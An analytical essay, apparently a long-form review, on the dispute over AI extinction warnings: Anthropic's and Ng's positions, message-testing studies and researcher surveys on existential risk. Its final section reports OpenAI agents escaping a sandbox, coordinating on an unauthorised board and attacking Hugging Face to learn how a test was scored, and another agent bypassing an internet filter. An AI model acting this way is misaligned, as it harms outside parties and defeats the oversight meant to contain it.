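People who regard the warnings as advertising will say that Anthropic kept the promise until doing so required a sacrifice, but those who regard them as sincere can reply that a pause by one lab does little good if less careful labs carry on. Both explanations fit, so the change doesn't show whether Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, though it gives outsiders less reason to take their word for it. Hinton's warning was more credible because he gave up a job to issue it, and the promise to pause was probably the largest sacrifice Anthropic had offered.

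Anthropic did risk losing business over its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In January the Pentagon was reportedly demanding that the company drop them before the two agreed a $200 million contract. Anthropic resisted, and the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. This is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up money for their beliefs, but the sum was small beside $7 billion a year, and the dispute was not about extinction.

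Some people who take the danger seriously also thought Amodei's conduct didn't match his words. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on how advanced AI might lead to bioterrorism, dictatorship or machines beyond human control. He thought AI this powerful might be one or two years away. To guard against a loss of control, he proposed starting with transparency laws such as SB 53, which would give lawmakers the evidence they needed to write binding rules later.

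Shakeel Hashim, who writes the newsletter Transformer, thought this plan was far too slow given the forecast. California took almost three years after the release of ChatGPT to enact a fairly mild transparency law. If binding rules took almost another three years, they would arrive after the systems Amodei was worried about. Hashim also objected that Amodei feared non-democratic countries with large data centres while letting such countries invest in Anthropic. He warned that such timid proposals made it easy to dismiss Amodei as another chief executive trying to shape regulation in his favour.

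Amodei's defence was that badly designed rules become "safety theater" and are hard to repeal. He also had to deal with an administration that treated even SB 53 as part of a frenzy. Still, Hashim's criticism is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. Sacks thought Anthropic was using fear to get burdensome rules, while Hashim complained that it asked for hardly any. A company that wanted the law to shut out its competitors would have done better to demand licences, as Sam Altman had suggested in 2023. Hashim's argument does support doubt about whether Amodei fully believes his own timetable, or is willing to act on it when doing so would reduce his influence.

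### Ng's letters

On 21 December 2025, a blog about AI in higher education reposted *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng's letter in The Batch explaining why people warn about extinction. The letter is probably from 2024, because in it Ng refers to "last year's Halloween edition" for the argument that exaggerated fears cause real harm, and he published a letter with almost those words as its title in late October 2023.

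Most of the motives he listed, including burdening competitors and attracting attention, were already in his Senate statement. He put the appeal to investors more sharply than before, writing that if a technology can destroy the world, "it has to be worth a lot!" He also described people who play the saviour. A company can claim that its product is safe, unlike its rivals' dangerous ones, and a legislator can promise to protect voters from a threat that colleagues ignore. Claiming to be safer than its rivals does give Anthropic an advantage, but a company can benefit from advertising safety when the danger is real, as carmakers do.

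By March 2026 Ng's criticism had moved on from extinction warnings. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026) he wrote that extinction had largely failed as a message and that "our community beat it back". He now worried about an "anti-AI coalition" that surveyed the public to find out which messages would turn people against AI. He expected many arguments about environmental damage, lost jobs, harm to children and the use of AI in warfare.

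Ng found AI-enabled warfare alarming and wanted serious work on AI's environmental effects. He also said he respected the honesty of anyone who sincerely feared extinction. But he objected to one-sided treatment of complicated issues by people who stood to gain from it. His example was big AI companies that call AI dangerous to block the free distribution of open models. That example has little to do with surveys of the public, and as in 2023, he named no company.

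Ng also had in mind a recent White House proposal that Congress prevent states from limiting AI development. He supported it because he thought a single bad state law might hold back AI everywhere. If campaigners found a message that persuaded state lawmakers, states could pass the kind of laws he wanted Congress to override.

### The British study and what it found

Ng said his information came from "a UK group" and credited the blog AI Panic with pointing him to it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the blog, had already accused AI safety groups of testing messages to manipulate the public, according to Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*.

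The study was very probably a trial that Social Change Lab published in March 2026. The lab studies protest movements, and its researchers include Markus Ostarek and Cathy Rogers. In its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab wrote that polls showed most people were concerned about AI but few acted on it. It wanted to give safety campaigners evidence they could use immediately to change that. It planned to compare messages about job losses, warfare, surveillance, existential risk and other harms, and asked for $52,750. It listed charitable foundations, but no AI company, among its recent funders.

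*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* summarises the results. The researchers assigned 3,467 British adults at random to read about different harms and then measured how willing they were to act. They had registered the design in advance. Their index of mobilisation put environmental harm at the top and human extinction at the bottom:

| Harm | Score on the index |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
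| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to human relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

These scores are not percentages of people, so they don't mean that the environment moved seven times as many participants as extinction did. More than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted whether someone would act.

Ng's remark about jobs and children fits a different study better. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people in 2025 and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. The British trial apparently had no separate message about children, so Ng, or the blog he relied on, may have combined the two studies. Both support his main point that extinction is a weak message.

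They don't show why. Ng credited his own side with winning the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues point instead to psychological barriers, including the difficulty of imagining very rapid change. The forum essay cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Good rebuttals could have caused that fall, but people could also have lost interest after two years of headlines and no disaster.

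The essay also compares the roughly 300 people who joined a London march against AI extinction risk with the 1,800 who signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. The comparison is unfair because marching takes much more time than signing a petition.

### Whether testing messages shows bad faith

Almost everyone who tries to change public opinion tests what to say. In May 2026 the consultancy Teneo published *Persuasion with Precision: Winning the AI Argument in the UK* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026). It used a randomised trial to find which arguments about AI change people's attitudes, and surveyed 2,004 adults, 102 MPs and 502 technology professionals. A health charity might likewise test whether smokers respond better to warnings about cancer or about money, and nobody would accuse it of lying if both warnings were true and it cared about both.

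Ng's suspicion is more serious when campaigners adopt a concern because it polls well, even though they don't share it. Some evidence suggests that campaigners choose other concerns to introduce people to the larger risks. The forum essay advises safety campaigners that "narrow harms open wide doors" and hopes that a parent worried about AI companions will gradually understand the larger risks. Later in 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages on groups of American conservatives and liberals. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that starts with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to recent incidents, and only then reaches catastrophe.

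A story told in this order is not necessarily deceptive, since the audience does eventually hear about catastrophe. A fairer test is whether the remedy fits the harm. If a campaign complains about a data centre's water use and asks for limits on it, the campaign's motives hardly matter. But if it asks to stop the data centre altogether, listeners should know whether the organisers would drop their objection if the water problem were solved. Any local reason to block a data centre is convenient for someone who wants to slow down AI in general. The essay concedes that the overlap between such campaigns and rules for the most advanced AI is its least proven claim.

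Many campaigners have also kept warning of extinction, although it is their least effective message. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who make videos about romance novels, climate change and technology got advice on how to warn their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Campaigners who merely promoted "whatever concerns they think will sway the public", as Ng put it, would have dropped extinction by then, though the event was organised and he might still call it an attempt to spread fear.

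### Nuclear power

To support his warning about propaganda, Ng wrote that oil companies spent years creating fear of nuclear energy, and that exaggerated worries about safety then held back nuclear power. He said this caused a huge increase in carbon dioxide emissions and millions of premature deaths from the air pollution produced by other fuels. He gave no source for the oil companies' role or the number of deaths.

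Even if all of it is true, the comparison fits only part of his case. Oil companies were attacking a rival industry, whereas the AI leaders he suspects are warning about a technology they build and sell themselves. A closer parallel would be a company with large reactors that tried to frighten the public about its competitors' small ones.

The comparison also assumes that fears about AI are overblown, which is the point in dispute. People can call fears about nuclear power overblown because they can compare the deaths from decades of operating reactors with the deaths from coal. No such record exists for AI systems more capable than people.

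But Ng is right that excessive caution can kill. Whether that is a good reason to reject a safety rule depends on the size of the extinction risk, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rule delays medical advances by a year and a million people die as a result. About 8 billion people are alive, so the rule would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000. Ng put the risk in his Senate scenario at 1 in 10 million. A rule that removed all of that risk would save 800 lives on average, far fewer than the delay would kill. If the risk were 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, a rule that removed a hundredth of it would save 8 million. The example of nuclear power is therefore a useful warning to people who already accept something like Ng's estimate, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept it.

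Clark had used the same history to argue for regulation. According to The Decoder, he said on X that simple transparency rules, which he likened to labels on food and medicine, could help AI avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that nuclear power had suffered. In his view, the industry should accept mild rules early because the public will demand harsh ones after an accident. Ng and Clark agree that overregulation damaged nuclear power, but disagree about whether warnings cause overregulation or help prevent it.

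### Whether the warnings sped AI up

Gary Marcus made nearly the opposite complaint in March 2026. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argued that people who wanted to slow AI down had accelerated it. He said that by insisting language models would soon change the world, they gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" and helped to make them rich. They also helped to convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. Marcus suggested that this was partly why Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, pressed Anthropic so hard over its restrictions on military use.

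This is criti-hype with larger consequences. Marcus also fears that false alarms will lead people to ignore a real one later. He still thinks society should do much more safety work, even if there are 10 or 20 years left.

The best evidence for Marcus is that people who worried about AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, which then competed to build it. In his speech Clark recalled walking around OpenAI's office with Amodei in the early years, both "a little frightened" by what they thought was coming. They went on building it, and by 2025 Clark expected the leading labs to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure in the following year. This supports the claim that belief in powerful AI drove some people to build it. But Marcus offers no comparison that would show whether speeches and open letters persuaded anyone else to pay for it.

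Investment and warnings both grew after ChatGPT, which gave investors a reason to invest apart from the warnings, so the timing doesn't show that the warnings drove investment. Hegseth's department did not have to rely on doomsday forecasts either. According to Amodei, the government was already using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, so officials could see for themselves what the technology did. The administration that was most eager to build quickly had taken its advice from Sacks, who called Anthropic's warnings fear-mongering.

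Marcus's argument also depends on the claims about the technology having been exaggerated. In the summer of 2025 he drafted a list of what language models couldn't do, and wrote that he struggled to find any field in which they truly acted without human help. Less than a year later, Mythos was finding security flaws by itself. He may still be right that human-level AI is not two or three years away, but the forecasts that impressed investors now look less exaggerated than they did then.

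He also repeats the distraction claim, saying "unrealistic melodrama" draws attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of such a distraction in their experiments.

Ng believes that the warnings attract investment and also lead to laws that slow AI down, and both could be true. But by early 2026, the main American laws to come out of the campaign only imposed fairly mild transparency requirements, while OpenAI was reportedly about to raise up to $100 billion. If the warnings had any net effect on the pace of development by then, they more likely sped it up than slowed it. However, the part of the message that would attract investors is the claim that very powerful AI is coming soon, and executives who think it will be wonderful make that claim at least as often as people who think it will be fatal.

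## 2016–2026: What AI researchers say in surveys

In 2023, Ng and Hinton wanted AI scientists to reach a rough consensus on the risks. The scientists have not done so, but people on both sides of the dispute cite surveys as evidence that the field agrees with them. In one survey, half the researchers put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. That looks hard to reconcile with another survey, in which only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

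### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It emails everyone it can reach and pays respondents. In the general version of its main question, it asks how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents instead get a version limited to the next 100 years, and others get one about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

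In 2016 AI Impacts asked only a broader question, which it has kept in later surveys. Respondents assign probabilities, totaling 100%, to five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median probability for the worst outcome in 2016 was 5%.

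The table takes its respondent numbers from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its medians from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and its dates from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Year by which machines have an even chance of outperforming people at every task |
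|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% on the general question | 2042 |

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the general question was 18.3%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%, and 26% gave an answer of at least 25%.

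Individual answers vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to the general question from 2023 and found that, even without the highest and lowest 5%, they ranged from 0% to 70%.

The 2023 survey question with a median answer of 5% covered both human extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive without control of their future. News headlines reported the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. AI Impacts says it can't tell how much of the probability respondents assign to extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low.

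### Asking for the main worry

The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, giving each answer up to three. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). In a separate question, 87% of researchers said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

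Karanam, who did most of the sorting, presented the result for Responsible AI UK, a research programme, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The title adds "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the data. Researchers who named a different main worry may still be concerned about the existential threat, just as a parent whose main worry about a school is bullying may still care about fire safety. Karanam does concede that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

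The size of each concern depends on how the answers are grouped. "Alignment and control" accounted for 4.0% of answers, "advanced AI" for 2.0% and "disempowerment" for 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these make up as much as 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Karanam similarly combined four categories about the use of AI and reached nearly 25%. Some alignment answers probably concern present systems, so 10.4% is an upper limit for worries about losing control of advanced AI. About nine in ten researchers named something else.

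### The Queensland panel

In June 2026 the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech published an assessment by 272 experts. The experts answered anonymously over several rounds and could read each other's reasons and revise their answers, a procedure called the Delphi method. Delphi panels are chosen for their expertise rather than sampled at random from a profession, so their averages do not show what AI researchers in general think.

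In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of experts about 24 risks between late 2025 and late 2030. For each risk in their field, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming companies and governments took no new precautions, the panel gave an average probability of catastrophic harm of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

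But "catastrophic" here meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. A million deaths would be about 1 in 8,000 people alive, and a severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. A panel member could therefore expect a catastrophe by 2030 while thinking extinction impossible. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, 800 million deaths, produced probability estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

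The University of Queensland's announcement, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), lists the three kinds of harm, but a reader could easily take "AI catastrophes" in the title to mean something closer to human extinction. The study is good evidence that many specialists expect serious trouble soon, but it provides little evidence about the risk that Ng calls science fiction.

### How the same 100 researchers can produce both headlines

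Suppose 100 researchers answer both the AI Impacts question and the UCL question. The individual answers below are invented, but the shares of researchers who answer at least 10% and at least 25% match the 2024 survey.

| Number of researchers | Probability each gives | Number who name existential risk as their main worry |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 0 |
| 24 | 5% | 0 |
| 25 | 10% | 0 |
| 26 | 50% | 3 |

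AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar is 10%, and the mean is 16.7%. A newspaper could accurately report either that half of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more, or that only 3% are most worried about this outcome.

Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents to the 2024 survey thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. A researcher can consider extinction possible and still worry more about a problem that already exists.

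This doesn't fully explain the gap. In the example, 23 people think an existential catastrophe is as likely as not and still name another worry. If the real samples held similar views, at least 16 in every 100 researchers would give a probability of 25% or more without naming a worry about losing control of AI. Some may have had a route to extinction in mind when they wrote "malicious use", since the AI Impacts question covers engineered plagues as well as loss of control. Others may expect the danger to arrive decades from now. But a sceptic could reasonably suspect that some people who write down 25% don't believe it the way they believe in a 25% chance of rain.

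### Who chooses to answer

About nine in ten people invited to each of the 2024 surveys did not take part. Scientific American reports that critics objected to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, partly because it left out venues devoted to AI ethics. Margaret Mitchell, a critic who had also criticised the pause letter, questioned who chooses to answer such a survey. People who fear AI may be more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about its future.

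AI Impacts has a good reply to part of this criticism. Its invitation doesn't mention risk, and about 95% of people who answered any question in the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

A rough calculation supports this reply. Only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the subject. Even if all of them gave answers above the median, removing them would move the median to what had been about the 45th percentile, where the answer was also 5%, according to AI Impacts. So risk advocates who rushed to take part did not produce the result. The calculation doesn't account for people who never replied.

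AI Impacts also criticises the UCL survey, giving its response rate as 4%, which counts only the people whose answers the UCL team analysed. The UCL team reports 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. That is the fair comparison with AI Impacts' own 15% for 2023, which counts everyone who answered at least one question. On that basis, AI Impacts' response rate was about twice UCL's, rather than nearly four times.

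Both surveys also have gaps. The UCL questionnaire was only in English. AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the frontier labs, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. The surveys therefore provide little information about the lab employees whose fears made news in 2026.

### How much the wording matters

In 2022 and 2023, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI. These answers can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. AI Impacts randomly assigned the wordings to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. This gives some support to Ng's argument that people overestimate the probability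 of disasters they can picture.

Forecast dates depend even more on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, respondents asked when machines would outperform people at every task gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. Those asked when machines would be able to do every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2098, although an occupation is made up of tasks.

The most extreme example comes from a different study, in which Karger and colleagues (2023) showed respondents some unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking for an answer in the form "1 in X". The estimated chance of extinction came out nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. The point about rounding is fair, but people may also use "5%" loosely to mean "unlikely, but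 I can't rule it out". Ng complained in 2023 that the arguments he had heard amounted to little more than that.

### Who runs the surveys, and how well researchers forecast

AI Impacts has ties to people who warn about AI. For its 2022 survey, it tested invitations with the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among others, and found no clear effect on how many people replied. Grace says that funding for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. That eases worries about individual donors, but funding may be easy to find because several donors share the same concern about AI.

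The UCL researchers, who study the relationship between technology and society, also have a position. They argue that policymakers should work on risks the public already cares about instead of speculating about the future. They chose an open question because they think asking for probabilities hides the diversity of researchers' opinions. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Queensland study and reviewed its design, but the bank had no obvious reason to want an alarming result. All three teams published their questions, so readers can judge the wording regardless of the motives behind it.

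Researchers also aren't good at predicting AI. Between 2022 and 2023, their estimated date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 12 years earlier, which suggests that ChatGPT, released in between, surprised many of them. Grace points out that forecasts that vary this much must be fairly inaccurate on average, although the group's combined answer could still be accurate.

Expertise may also add less than one would expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AI experts, people with outstanding forecasting records and members of the public predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Their median predictions were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively. They differed much more about the longer term, with the public's median date for AI that could complete eight-hour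 tasks being 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts.

Because researchers forecast poorly, their exact figures may be too high or too low. This does not favour the sceptics, because in each AI Impacts survey since 2016 researchers have expected powerful AI sooner than in the one before. Grace's main, more modest defence of her surveys is that the answers disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

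### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 researchers, engineers and graduate students and received 111 replies. The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

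The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the warnings. Field's main example is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. This is a central step in the case for existential risk. Field writes that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but a table in the same paper implies that at least 37% had. In the table, 63% had either never heard of the idea or had only heard of it, so the rest must have known at least a little about it.

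Many experts who dismiss the danger may not know the argument they are rejecting, but Field's survey doesn't show that learning it would change their minds. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so their knowledge may be a result of their concern rather than its cause. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme with which Field was affiliated. AI Impacts, with a far larger sample, found only a weak connection between thinking about the subject and being worried about it. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities that were similar to those of other respondents or somewhat higher.

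Field also found that about 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. Ng's position is fairly close to theirs, since he thought the risk was greatly exaggerated but asked Congress to fund research into catastrophic scenarios.

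To find the source of the disagreement, Jascha Bareis and his colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. According to the summary in Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), a significant portion of the authors described AI in human terms, and some credited it with consciousness. Authors often moved from existing AI to a hypothetical general intelligence and calculated when it might escape control. They paid little attention to the chips, electricity, companies and political decisions that such a system would depend on.

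The neglect of infrastructure is a serious gap, because an AI system that improves itself quickly would still need hardware that people build and power, and this might give them time to intervene. The findings about consciousness matter less, because the case for the risk doesn't require machines to be conscious. A paper that assumes a conscious machine makes a poor case, but others may make a better one. The reviewers searched two databases of academic papers, so they would have missed arguments made in books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They also complain that computer scientists and philosophers dominate the discussion, but acknowledge that critics publish in places their search did not cover.

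### Neither fringe nor consensus

Half of the researchers who responded to AI Impacts gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something as bad, which is evidence against calling the fear of extinction fringe. Even if they all exaggerated the risk, they did not treat the idea as absurd. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but that 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

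Saying that researchers agree humanity is in danger is just as misleading, because nearly half of those who answered in 2024 put the risk below 10%. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, half the respondents thought the argument for it was probably wrong.

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. But when asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower, and 29% chose the present pace. Risk advocates can therefore cite the survey as support for more safety research, but not for a pause.

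Opinion may have shifted since then. The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of them wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it, in what appears to be the same poll. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect to be good. With so few respondents, each percentage could be off by about ten points even if the sample were random. The questions also differ from those AI Impacts asked, so the poll is only weak evidence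 of a change.

People who ask a chatbot what experts think may get a false impression of agreement. In November 2026 Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the researchers' in 2024, but nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including the published survey results.

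## July to December 2026: The Anthropic resignation and the renewed dispute

Much of the alarm about AI in the autumn of 2026 goes back to an incident that July. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that take actions by themselves, such as running programs or visiting websites, could hack. It had meant to keep them in a sealed environment, but between 11 and 13 July they got out and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The testing organisation METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

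Risk advocates had predicted for years that a system might take harmful steps in pursuing an ordinary goal. Jack Clark's example was a boat in a video game, but this incident harmed a real company. It also counts against Yann LeCun's argument in the Munk Debate that nobody would build an unsafe system, since a leading lab had just run one.

Melanie Mitchell, LeCun's partner in that debate, blamed OpenAI. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, reports her view that the break-in was possible because the company had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left a route to the internet. She said the operators could have switched the system off at any time, had they been paying attention. She may well be right, but they first had to know something was wrong, and OpenAI found out late. According to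 its own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

The incident is weak evidence about extinction. The agents broke into a website to learn about a test, whereas an AI system trying to kill everyone would have to persist against determined opposition and gain control of weapons or vital infrastructure. Dario Amodei feared an outcome between these two. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian news report, he thought that within 6 to 12 months a "swarm" of runaway models might take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Unlike most forecasts in this dispute, this one can be checked by the autumn of 2027.

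### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026).

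Coxon anticipated the charge of hype, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." and that "this is not a marketing stunt". He said many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press, but told him in private that they were afraid. If he is right, many AI company leaders have been playing down the danger in public, whereas Andrew Ng suspects the companies of exaggerating it. Internal messages might show which of them is right, but Coxon didn't publish any.

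He also tried to explain why people who believe this keep building AI. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but were racing to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called this an arrogant gamble that no one should launch from a private company's Slack. The founders of both labs had used the same reasoning to justify working at the frontier, and Coxon had apparently found it persuasive at first. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he had joined Anthropic earlier that year partly because of its reputation for safety.

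Two people still working at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought Anthropic was "trying its best", and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. TechCentral.ie quotes both Hubinger and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. This may be because people worry more as they learn more, but many of the company's senior people would probably be worried whatever they had learned there, since its founders already took the danger seriously when they started it.

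Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", according to Prospect. Hinton has also called all such figures wild guesses, so his approval lends the number little support.

Anthropic responded that it was building "models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". This doesn't answer Hubinger, who was talking about future systems. TechCentral.ie adds that Anthropic had refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model, Mythos 5.1, before release.

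#### What Coxon gave up, and what he left out

Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* contrasts him with other AI researchers, especially at Google, who quit over safety only after their shares had vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he stood to lose money if people took his criticism of that company seriously.

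Coxon also had something to gain. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, points out that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, while Coxon has most of his career ahead of him, so Coxon had more to lose and to gain. His sacrifice is still good evidence that he meant what he said, which few of his critics doubted.

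Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, found the post vague, with no proof and no examples that a regulator could act on. She noted that the journalist Taylor Lorenz had accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Coxon told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he worried that pressure to move fast would lead teams to cut corners. His claim that the company wasn't acting responsibly therefore seems to be about its taking part in the race at all rather than any specific wrongdoing.

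He suggested remedies only in general terms. In the thread he was optimistic that American labs could agree on a pace, because "warning shots" such as the attack on Hugging Face had made agreement easier. He thought preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also told Axios that the industry was sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and used that fear to justify pushing ahead.

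### Science fiction or engineering

Ng told Bloomberg TV on 17 September that he had been "quite dismayed over the past two weeks". He accused the industry of stoking fear for its own ends, as he said it had done earlier in the AI boom. "This wave of PR has kicked up again, for probably similar purposes," he said, according to Asianet Newsable. He accepted that AI brings real risks, including to cybersecurity, but wanted companies to work on testing and safeguards as "practical engineering problems".

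He explained his reasons more fully in October at a conference in New Delhi, covered in NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026). He said it was ridiculous for a business to claim that it could wipe out humanity, "because technology just doesn't work that way". He called what happened at Hugging Face a set of engineering problems and credited OpenAI with taking its agents' security much more seriously afterwards. He said people can't control aeroplanes perfectly either, but they control them pretty well after repeatedly finding and fixing problems.

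Most technology does become safer this way, but only if people survive each failure and learn from it. Risk advocates fear a failure that leaves nobody to investigate. Ng could reply that smaller failures will come first, as David McAllester expected in 2015. The July break-in supports that reply, since it provided an early lesson and did fairly little damage. But OpenAI had not fully learned that lesson by 20 September, when another of its agents bypassed a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

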